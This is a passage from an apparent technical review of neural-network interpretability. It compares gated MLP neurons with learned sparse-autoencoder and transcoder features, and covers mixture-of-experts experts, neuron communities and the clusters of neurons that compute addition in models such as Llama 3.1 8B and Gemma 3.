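With the gate frozen, a circuit of the two highest-scoring neurons would leave out A, although removing A has a larger effect than removing C. The half rule ranks C first, ahead of A and B, which each have a larger effect when removed. It does so because conservation requires A and B to share a total of 6, even though each is necessary for all of it. Testing the finished circuit in the original model can reveal that something is missing, but the scores used to select the circuit would not show what.

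### Changing the gate alone

An intervention on one factor measures its effect without a rule for dividing credit. A researcher could take the gate value from another text, leave the up sum as it was, and observe what the model does. Suppose the other text has a gate value of 1 and an up sum of 1. The four combinations give these activations:

| | Up sum 3 | Up sum 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate value 2 | 6 | 2 |
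| Gate value 1 | 3 | 1 |

Replacing only the gate value lowers the activation by 3, replacing only the up sum lowers it by 4, and replacing both lowers it by 5. The separate effects add up to 7, which exceeds the joint effect by 2. This excess is the interaction, (2 − 1) × (3 − 1). Splitting the interaction equally credits the gate with 2 of the total decrease of 5 and the up sum with 3, but a researcher who reports all three measured changes doesn't need to split it.

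Such an experiment can also reveal a difference between the branches that is hidden when they get equal shares of the credit. For the "review" neuron, swapping in a gate value from a text where no verb is coming should stop the neuron from either promoting or suppressing "review". Swapping in an up sum from a text where "review" is unlikely should make the neuron suppress the word. If both predictions held, and other behaviours stayed the same, each branch would pass the intervention test with its own description. If changing either sum only weakened the same effect, one description of the whole neuron would be enough.

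The main risk of combining a gate value from one text with an up sum from another is producing a state that the model never reaches on real text, since the two sums normally come from the same residual stream. The researcher should therefore check that similar combinations occur naturally. Arora and colleagues intervene on whole neurons, which tests the neuron as a unit but does not show whether its branches would also pass such a test.

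## Neurons compared with learned features

Researchers usually chose learned features over neurons because early comparisons clearly favoured learned features. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are much closer. Most of the models in these newer comparisons have gated layers, so either gating made neurons better units or researchers have started to measure neurons better.

### The older case against neurons

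Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in their influential *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested whether learned features merely copied neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. They then took a random sample from a dictionary of about a million features and correlated each feature's activation with that of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 percent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. When the researchers read the texts that activated some of these features and their best-matching neurons, they found almost no resemblance.

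They also tested how easy 100 random features and 100 random neurons were to describe. A language model wrote an explanation of each unit from some of its activations, then used the explanation to predict other activations. On average, its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. The researchers also examined a separate sample of 50 features and 50 neurons themselves, and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

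The low correlations show that the dictionary contains much that no single neuron represents, but they are weaker and less direct evidence against neurons as the unit of analysis than the description test is. If five neurons in different layers each contribute to a concept, the residual stream may have a feature for it that correlates only weakly with any of the five, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. The 82 percent figure also counts every feature equally, however rarely it is active.

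Ameisen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, then compared neurons and transcoders as sparse replacements for feed-forward layers. The neurons were worse at reconstructing the layers' outputs and at preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this result in Gemma 3 4B. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons only by activation size and never ran their own circuit-tracing method on neurons. Activation size is a doubtful criterion for gated neurons because it depends on the arbitrary scale of the up vector.

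### Measuring before the down vectors

Arora and colleagues found that much of the neurons' apparent disadvantage came from where researchers had measured them. Many earlier comparisons used the entries of a feed-forward layer's output as "neurons", but each entry mixes the activations of many neurons.

To measure the difference, they used four templates for subject-verb agreement. The simplest is "The parents…". The others either put more words between the subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars…", or put the verb inside a relative clause. For each template, they scored the units in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences, took the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and tested its faithfulness on 40 other pairs.

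When units were scored with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. The attribution scores help explain this difference. A few neurons had very high scores, so a circuit needed fewer neurons to reach a given total effect. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread through the model's depth, while the highest-scoring output entries were concentrated in the last two layers.

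The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues closed that gap by switching to RelP. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing those neurons from the full model eliminated nearly all of that preference. RelP improved the circuits of learned features only slightly or not at all. Switching to RelP can't have inflated the neurons' faithfulness, because the final test uses the original model.

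Neurons also came close to learned features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In Llama, neurons still gave small circuits when the researchers scored units without a paired sentence. The comparison between neurons and learned features somewhat favored the features, since a circuit could include an autoencoder's error term.

An explanation based on 200 neurons is longer than it sounds, though. The figure counts a neuron at two token positions as two units, and a full circuit also includes connections. In a separate test that started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach faithfulness above 80 percent. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Grammatical number in fixed templates is also a much narrower task than most behaviours an auditor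 would want to explain.

### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment tested whether neurons could explain a chain of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had traced these steps in one of their models using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

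They kept every neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5 percent of the total score of the model's five likeliest next tokens. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

- "capital" (6 neurons)
- "state" (6)
- "Dallas" (2)
- "Texas" (2)
- "say a capital" (4)
- "say Austin" (3)

They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any other group except "state" also changed the top answer in line with that group's description.

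A single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, had a large effect on the model's answers to the broader set of 50 such questions. According to its automatic description, its negative activations respond to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By rescaling those activations, the researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of the questions.

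These results are good evidence that behaviour changes as the descriptions predict, which is one part of the intervention test. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions fitted the proposed explanation, and the other 234 also had high attribution scores. The failure of the "state" group shows that a plausible description and a high score don't guarantee an effect. Arora and colleagues also left out 12 neurons that were active in every dataset, because they judged that these neurons carried no task-specific information.

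The test also requires other behaviours to stay the same, which Shabalin and Piotrowski checked in a different experiment. They found 41 neurons in Gemma 3 27B linked to expressions of distress, which the model produces when users keep rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They multiplied these neurons' down vectors by −4, so that each neuron wrote the opposite of its usual output at four times the strength. An AI judge scored the final reply at least 5 out of 10 for frustration in 66 percent of conversations before the change and 31 percent after it. The model's scores on two standard benchmarks, of general knowledge and truthfulness, stayed the same to three decimal places.

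Arora and colleagues' study of addition shows how a neuron can have a clear role that its description misses. They gave the model 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores distinguished sums by their last digit. They found at least one that did this well for each digit. As a check, they repeated the search using the sums' remainders after division by 3 and 7, which decimal addition doesn't need, and found no neuron that did much better than chance.

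The negative side of neuron 10436 in layer 28 separates sums ending in 7 from other sums almost perfectly. Its automatic description is about years such as 2017 and 1797 in discussions of US presidents. Both years end in 7, and the description fits the texts it came from, but a reader would be unlikely to guess from it that the neuron helps with addition, so a search by description alone would probably miss it.

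### Scores on standard benchmarks

Researchers have also given neurons the tests they use to rate dictionaries. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applied SAEBench, a public set of such tests, to five models. It treated each neuron's activation as a feature activation and its down vector as the feature's direction. The table gives three results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The last column is for a model with random weights, whose neurons have learned nothing.

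| Measure | Neurons | Ten largest neurons only | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Neurons, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Variance explained | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 |

Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general one, as in the earlier example of "short". Sparse probing measures how accurately a simple classifier detects a property of the text, such as sentiment, from a few units. Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons and learned features are about equally interpretable. Their own reading of the units' texts supported this, since they found conceptual units almost as easily among neurons as in the dictionaries.

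The random model weakens that conclusion. Its neurons also have almost no absorption, so a low absorption score doesn't show that units represent general concepts well. There may be no specific features to absorb the general ones. On sparse probing, the random model scores only 0.029 below the trained neurons and 0.056 below the transcoder, so this benchmark can't distinguish good units from mediocre ones very sharply.

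The ten largest neurons explain only 16 percent of the variance. But Ye and colleagues' rule may underrate gated neurons, because it keeps the largest values and so discards strong negative activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski split neurons by sign before running a similar test on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they selected the one unit that best separated the two classes and scored it on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). Neurons averaged higher than learned features in all eight models, from 0.856 against 0.845 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.851 against 0.780 in Gemma 2 2B. They caution that a unit can score well on a concept without representing it.

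### Learned features that copy neurons

Ye and colleagues also found that most features in a transcoder have no similar neuron in the layer it imitates. They suggest that the transcoder may be creating new features instead of translating the layer's own. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

A transcoder feature has one direction that it reads (its encoder) and one that it writes (its decoder). Shabalin and Piotrowski call it a neuron feature if both directions closely match the same neuron. The encoder must have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, with one of the neuron's effective encoders, *u* + *g* or *u* − *g*, and the decoder must meet the same threshold with the neuron's down vector. In most of the transcoders, these features form a distinct cluster rather than the end of a continuous range.

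Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but a large part of what is active. The table shows their shares in Gemma 3 models, measured two-thirds of the way through each model with a threshold of 0.6.

| Model size | Share of dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% |

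The two shares differ so much because neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features, on average. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues counted dictionary entries, which can make neurons look irrelevant even when the most frequently active features resemble them. However, their dictionary described the residual stream, so it may contain fewer copies of neurons than a transcoder would.

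The rising trend in the table is partly an effect of dictionary size. All four transcoders have 262,144 features per layer, while the number of neurons per layer triples from the smallest model to the largest, so there are more neurons to copy. The trend also depends on the threshold and the layer. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model, neuron features make up 48, 53, 43 and 55 percent of active features. Across all 13 transcoders, this stricter measure ranges from 14 to 59 percent. It is therefore safer to say that neuron features make up about half of the activity in later layers of many models than to rely on the 82.8 percent figure.

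Neuron features are also more selective than the neurons they copy. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 strongest. The feature may therefore respond to only some of the contexts that the neuron responds to.

Transcoders copy neurons, as one would expect, since they are trained to reproduce a sum of the neurons' outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this more directly by training a new gated layer, with as many neurons as the original, to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. It reproduced 72.6 percent of the original neurons at the 0.7 threshold, while a layer half as wide reproduced only 28.2 percent. This is further evidence for neurons on the independence test, because training on the layer's behaviour can recover many of them without access to the weights. But a neuron can have several meanings, and its copy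 may have them too.

### Features that match no neuron

A transcoder's value depends heavily on its remaining features. If they describe real computations spread over many neurons, then neurons alone are an inadequate basis. If they mainly help the transcoder fit its training target, they could mislead an auditor.

Shabalin and Piotrowski first compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer. A Jacobian shows how much each output entry would change if each input entry changed slightly. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement comes from neuron features, since the cosine was still about 0.3 with only those features included and about 0.05 with only the other features.

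Still, 0.3 is low, so the transcoder as a whole responds to small changes quite differently from the layer. In later layers, an equal number of the most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. This comparison favours neurons because their Jacobian is part of the layer's. It also concerns only small changes, while most interventions silence a unit completely.

They then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point and counted the features that appeared in both. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In a dictionary of about a million, 22,000 recurred, including 10,500 neuron features. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. The layer has 20,480 sign-split neurons, which require no training to find.

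These transcoders all kept a fixed number of features active per token. The result was quite different with JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own activation threshold. In a dictionary of 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report these features but don't explain them. Their abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer is therefore too broad. This exception matters because the Gemma 3 transcoders in the table above also use JumpReLU.

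In the fixed-number design, the encoders of features that matched no neuron often stayed close to their random initial directions, with a median cosine of 0.48, while those of features that did match a neuron had turned almost completely away from theirs. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active features of both kinds had turned substantially from their initial directions. An auditor who finds a feature without a matching neuron should therefore check how the dictionary was trained before deciding whether the feature is real.

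Feucht and colleagues (2026) had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write to a small set of output directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same directions. Of these, 63 had decoders closely aligned with a neuron, and the other 24 were less closely aligned. To test causal effects, they then subtracted the contributions of different groups from the layer's output.

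| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| The 24 less aligned features | no noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the closely aligned features have strong causal effects and that the other 24 are probably artefacts of training. The results only partly support this. If the 24 features did nothing, removing all 87 would leave accuracy at about 75 percent, but it falls to 30.6 percent. The 24 features seem to matter once the other 63 are gone, which removing only one group at a time would not have shown. Perhaps the 24 partly duplicate the 63.

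This objection does not overturn the main result. Removing 28 neurons damaged addition slightly more than removing 87 learned features, so neurons are the more compact unit for this behaviour. But addition may be unusually favourable to neurons, since Feucht and colleagues had already shown that a few neurons are responsible for it.

### Where learned features do better

Transcoders are clearly better at reconstructing a layer's output. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than the variance of the output, so predicting the average output every time would have been more accurate. They reduced the error by training one linear map per layer to correct the output of the neurons they kept. The model's predictions were then closer to the original model's than when transcoders were used, although the reconstruction was still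 worse.

Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no bearing on the model's behaviour. That may be true, but the comparison isn't quite even, because they trained the linear maps partly to preserve the model's predictions, whereas transcoders learn to reproduce the layer's output. On a measure of how completely a traced circuit accounts for an answer, Google's transcoders for Gemma did better than neurons when 10 to 100 units were active per token, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's own fixed-number transcoders did not.

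Learned features are also better at representing specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the unit that best distinguished texts with the whole pair from texts with only one of its words. They checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated this unit. It did for 75.6 percent of the pairs when they used transcoder features, and for almost none when they used neurons.

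The neurons still told the texts apart well, so their activations contained the information. But none of the selected neurons was mainly about its word pair. The counts alone would lead one to expect this, because the researchers chose the 1,500 pairs from 11,614 frequent ones, which already outnumber the 10,240 neurons in a layer, and a model must represent much more than word pairs. A larger dictionary has room for such features, but training doesn't always produce them. In Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 21.7 percent for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes, 2.6 percent for an ordinary one and 0.6 percent for neurons.

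For the range test, the most important difference between neurons and learned features appears at moderate activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed an AI judge ten texts for each of two units and asked which unit had been active on another text. The judge did about equally well with neurons and transcoder features when all the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the example texts came from the whole range of activations. The texts that activate a neuron most strongly often share a theme, while those from its whole range fall into several clusters, as with the neuron for "red" and "transparent". A description written from the top examples is therefore more likely to mislead for a neuron than for a learned feature.

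Learned features are also less specific when they activate weakly. Templeton and colleagues found that their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. These inputs are still related to the bridge, whereas a polysemantic neuron responds to clusters of inputs that are unrelated to each other.

Neurons are also less useful in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of active features that copy a neuron rises from near zero in the first layers to more than half by the middle of the model. In circuits that Shabalin and Piotrowski traced with nine transcoders, neuron features made up 10 to 33 percent of the units in the first third of the layers and 39 to 70 percent in the last third. They suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them poor targets for a transcoder to copy. The word-pair test also used early layers,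 so it doesn't show how well neurons would do on specific concepts in later layers.

### Whether gating is the cause

Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may let a model store more concepts while still using few neurons at a time. They offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

Gating might help for two reasons. The double checking that Gerstner and Schütze found should reduce false alarms, and multiplication makes strong activations rarer and larger. If all weighted sums are normally distributed around zero and a neuron's gate and up sums are independent, the strongest 1 percent of activations account for about 32 percent of total squared activation in a neuron with a ReLU gate, compared with about 14 percent in an ordinary ReLU neuron.

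When so much of the output comes from a few strong activations, a circuit can leave out more neurons with little effect on it. But this calculation doesn't depend on what the neurons have learned, so it would apply equally to random weights. Gating could therefore make circuits smaller without making any neuron easier to describe. On the four tests, it might improve economy without improving range.

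The experiments don't separate the effect of gating from that of better measurement. The hundredfold reduction in circuit size came from measuring the same gated model at a different point, so gating can't explain the difference between those two results. Every model in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison has gated layers, so there is no ungated model to compare them with. Ye and colleagues included the ungated GPT-2 and Pythia-70M alongside gated Gemma and Llama models. But the ungated models are also older and smaller and were trained on different data, so a difference in scores could have many causes. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders can't use the 2024 result as evidence about either kind of layer.

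A proper test would train gated and ungated models with the same number of parameters on the same data in the same order, as Ge and colleagues did when they compared two kinds of gate. It would need several model sizes and random starting points, and should include a third kind of model with ungated neurons that square their positive sums. Under the same assumptions as before, the strongest 1 percent of activations in such a neuron account for about 37 percent of the total. If these models had circuits as small as the gated ones, the likely cause would be how steeply activations grow rather than the combining of two different sums.

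The measurements would have to be fair to both gated and ungated layers. At equal parameter counts, a gated layer has a third fewer neurons, but each can write in two directions, so the researchers should report circuit sizes with and without splitting neurons by sign. Because RelP halves credit only at products, it treats the two designs differently, and the researchers should check its rankings by removing neurons one at a time and also in groups where neurons may duplicate one another. Circuit size alone can't show whether gating makes neurons more meaningful, so they should also test neuron descriptions on both moderate activations and the strongest ones.

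## Units larger than a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the neuron for both "red" and "transparent", and could often tell which meaning applied from the other neurons active in the same text. If neurons depend on one another like this, a group of them might be a better unit of analysis than a single neuron. Some models have built-in groups, such as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, but in others researchers have to search for them. A group may replace the neuron as the unit of analysis, or it may only organise neurons that already have their own meanings.

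### The router as a second gate

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small feed-forward blocks, the experts. For each token, a router computes a score for every expert from the residual stream, selects the few with the highest scores and gives each a weight. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write the output of such a layer in a form equivalent to

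layer output = Σₑ *pₑ* Σₖ Swish(*gₑₖ·x*) × (*uₑₖ·x*) × *dₑₖ*,

where *pₑ* is the weight of expert *e*, and the other terms are the usual gate, up and down vectors of neuron *k* in that expert. Each neuron's contribution is now a product of three numbers. With a router weight of 0.25, a gate value of 2 and an up sum of 3, the neuron adds 1.5 times its down vector.

| | Gate inside a neuron | Router |
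|---|---|---|
| What it scales | one neuron | every neuron in an expert |
| Value when closed | small and negative | exactly zero |
| Largest value | no limit | usually 1 |
| What it depends on | the neuron's own gate sum | the scores of all experts |

Unselected experts add nothing to the output, so they cannot leak signal as closed gates do. The router selects experts by comparing their scores, so an expert can drop out because another's score rose, even if its own stayed the same. A complete account of when an expert is active must therefore include the other experts' scores. Within a selected expert, the router scales every neuron's output equally, preserving signs and relative sizes. It can set a context for the whole expert, but it cannot separate two meanings of one neuron on the same token.

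### Whole experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) propose the expert as a unit of analysis. They argue that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in dense models, which use one feed-forward block for every token. The router also sends each expert a limited range of tokens, so a single description might fit the whole expert.

To compare neurons, they used 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They picked the *k* neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If one neuron does about as well as 64, the concept is probably concentrated in that neuron. They tried this in every layer of 12 models, and in every expert if a model had experts, and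 reported the best result for each concept. For each expert, they used only the tokens the router had sent to it.

At *k* = 1, expert neurons often scored close to their best, while dense models did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Among the models with experts, Mixtral-8x7B, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6 percent.

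The design favours experts in two ways. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, so with *k* = 1 the search tries 6,144 neurons and keeps the best, compared with 48 in a dense model of the same depth. Models with sparser routing usually have more experts, so the trend with sparsity has the same problem. Using only routed tokens can also inflate the F1 score, which penalises both missed examples and false alarms. A classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data, but 0.95 if the router sends the expert nine examples of the concept for every non-example. Unless the classes are rebalanced after routing, some of the expert's score is due to the router's selection of tokens.

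Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe every expert in 14 layers of three models, using the passages where the expert's output was strongest. A second model used the description to tell passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8. The experts had narrow functions, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX or continuing text about the administrative geography of Iran.

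A further test used new sentences written from the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts, each with a word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should promote. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the promoted word in its layer, or among the top eight. OLMoE activates only 8 of its 64 experts per token, however, so any selected expert that raises the promoted word at all is automatically in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 percent of the time, but it would leave out a random expert about 88 percent of the time. The router's consistent selection of each expert on the sentences written for it is better evidence. The test also calculates contributions without removing the expert, so it only partly covers the intervention test.

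In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, each with about a million learned features, on the outputs of three mixture-of-experts layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since each layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, they could calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to each feature. In layer 30, the highest router weight averaged 0.231, but the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied an average of 51 percent of the positive contributions. The experts' effects are therefore more unequal than their router weights.

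This is preliminary evidence, from one model, that a few experts carry most of the influence on any one feature. Each of the 128 experts was a main contributor to some features, so the result does not mean that a few experts dominate the layer. Based on the reported shares, an average expert in layer 30 was a main contributor to more than 9,000 features, though the exact count depends on the size of the dictionary. One expert's features mostly concerned Java and Android, and another's concerned web pages, but a label such as "Java" clearly leaves out most of what an expert can write. Experts are useful for finding where a topic is handled, but explaining what an expert does still requires smaller units inside it.

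### Neurons across expert boundaries

Zhou and colleagues asked whether the neurons that matter for a subject are concentrated in particular experts. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, which is the product of the router weight, the activation and the length of the down vector, combined over many tokens. Including the down vector's length avoids the scaling problem of raw activations. Their texts fell into nine groups covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each group, they selected the highest-scoring 6.25 percent of neurons in every layer of six models.

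Two separate samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of their selected neurons, and samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 percent. Random selection would give about 6 percent. Some of the overlap within a group arises because both samples use the same experts. To remove this effect, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert supplied the same number of neurons but chose them at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the samples also shared more neurons within the experts than chance would produce.

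A given group's exclusive neurons (those selected for no other group) were still concentrated in some experts. The 13 to 23 percent of experts with an unusually large share together held 66 to 83 percent of them. The router also tended to select these experts for that kind of text. But the same experts contained neurons for other subjects, so both sides of the dispute over specialisation can be partly right. An expert can lean towards mathematics without being devoted to it.

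Comparisons between checkpoints early in training support the same conclusion. The ranking of neurons kept changing, while the ranking of experts was comparatively stable. A description of an expert could therefore still seem accurate after its neurons had changed roles.

The word-pair test also supports using neurons inside experts, rather than the experts themselves, as the unit of analysis. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, matched 20.1 percent of common word pairs, while neurons in the dense Gemma 3 4B matched almost none. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models can represent such specific concepts because these models have many more neurons. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of having more neurons from the effect of routing, but in either case the units that match the word pairs are neurons.

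Cleaner neurons don't make the layer's output easier to interpret. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small language models and had a language model describe individual entries of the feed-forward output. They scored how much better each description fitted its own entry than other entries. The score was 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for a standard mixture of experts, whose experts all write to the same entries. It rose to 0.523 in a third design, where each expert had eight neurons and wrote to one entry of its own. The architecture of this design makes each expert and its output entry a single unit. Its loss was 2.417, higher than the standard mixture's 2.22.

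### Communities of neurons

Even in a dense model, some neurons may regularly work together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B without specifying in advance what the groups should do.

1. On each of 10 million prompts, they scored every neuron at the last token by its activation times the gradient of the likeliest next token's log-probability. They ignored the sign and kept the top five neurons in each layer.
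2. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared in these lists together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. A clustering algorithm divided the network of links into communities. They ran it at six levels of coarseness and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.
4. On another 10 million prompts, they tested whether removing a community changed the model's prediction, and whether the prediction survived when they kept the community and removed the other neurons in the same layers.

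In the last step, they always kept a few neurons that matter on more than a fifth of all prompts. They also checked that removing the whole set of layers changed the prediction, since otherwise any group of neurons would pass.

At one level of coarseness, 5,281 of the communities found by the search passed the tests on at least ten new prompts. According to a language model's classification, 42 percent of these complete common phrases such as "each other", and about 20 percent suppress a particular word. Only 2.9 percent deal with grammar, but they account for 15.3 percent of the prompts that the classified communities cover.

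One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The table shows how much the next-word probabilities changed on prompts ending in "an", measured as KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes.

| What they removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| Everything except four always-important neurons | 3.15 |
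| Everything except those four and the six | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Removing only the six community neurons did more damage than removing them along with nearly all the other neurons in those layers, so the other neurons apparently push the prediction in the wrong direction when the six are missing.

With most other neurons in these layers already removed, Shilov and colleagues then removed members one at a time. Removing any single member left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing the two most important raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. A researcher who silenced only one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six mattered, so the community is the right unit for this intervention test. It may not be needed for the description, because the six neurons seem to support much the same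 outcome, and one of them alone recovers most of the effect.

Other communities are organised differently. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so that neuron would have passed an intervention test on its own.

Communities cover only part of what the model does. Some community accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3 percent. In a smaller comparison, the real communities covered 9.9 percent of prompts and communities with shuffled members 2.9 percent, so some of the coverage comes from having many groups to try. Choosing neurons by how strongly they write, without using the gradient, gave 2.7 percent, no better than shuffling. That result is a reason to be cautious about Zhou and colleagues' score, which also measures size alone.

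The boundaries of a community are also less certain than those of a neuron. They change with the prompts and with how coarse the grouping is. At any one level of coarseness, the algorithm puts each neuron in only one community, even if the neuron takes part in several computations. Communities therefore work better as units to intervene on than as independent units.

### Neurons that add

The members of the "an" community appear to do similar work, whereas *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of neurons that do different work. These are the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that Shabalin and Piotrowski later compared with transcoder features, and their result exists only in their combined output. When Feucht and colleagues kept these neurons and removed all the others in the layer, accuracy fell only from 95 to 86 percent.

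The same neurons help the model answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. The model stores the sum as a position on each of several circles with different periods. For example, 22 is at 72 degrees on the circle with a period of 10, the same position as 2, and at 144 degrees on the circle with a period of 5. The 28 neurons form six clusters, which write to separate circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

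A single neuron can only add or subtract its down vector, so everything it writes lies on one line, and it can't reach all the positions on most of these circles. Reaching five directions in a plane takes at least two neurons whose down vectors aren't parallel. Feucht and colleagues found that the vectors written by the neurons in a cluster add up to one that points towards the right answer. The smallest unit that represents, say, the sum's remainder after division by 5 is therefore the cluster rather than the neuron.

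The circle with a period of 2 is the exception, because odd and even are opposite ends of a line. Its two neurons are simple to describe. One is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other is active when two even numbers give an even sum. When Feucht and colleagues removed both, the model shifted probability to neighbouring answers that were odd instead of even, or the reverse.

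Multiplication suits this task because of the identity

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*.

If *α* and *β* are the angles of the two numbers on a circle, two bilinear neurons can compute cos(*α* + *β*), and two more can compute sin(*α* + *β*). Feucht and colleagues don't show that the model follows this formula exactly. But in questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number mainly with the gate vector and the other with the up vector. In questions about hours, for example, the gate of neuron 8887 opens when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up sum responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Describing the gate and up sums separately is informative for such a neuron, even though only the cluster represents the answer. In plain sums such as 18 + 4, both vectors of every neuron read both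 numbers.

Feucht and colleagues first found a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the answer, then used a threshold to select the 28 neurons whose down vectors lie sufficiently within it. Keeping only these neurons reduced accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the group lacks some neurons with long periods. Shilov and colleagues' gradient score ranked 17 of the 28 among the top 40 neurons of that layer for plain addition, but their search produced an addition community of only eight neurons across two layers. The methods identify a common core of neurons but set different boundaries for the group.

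### Fillers and roles

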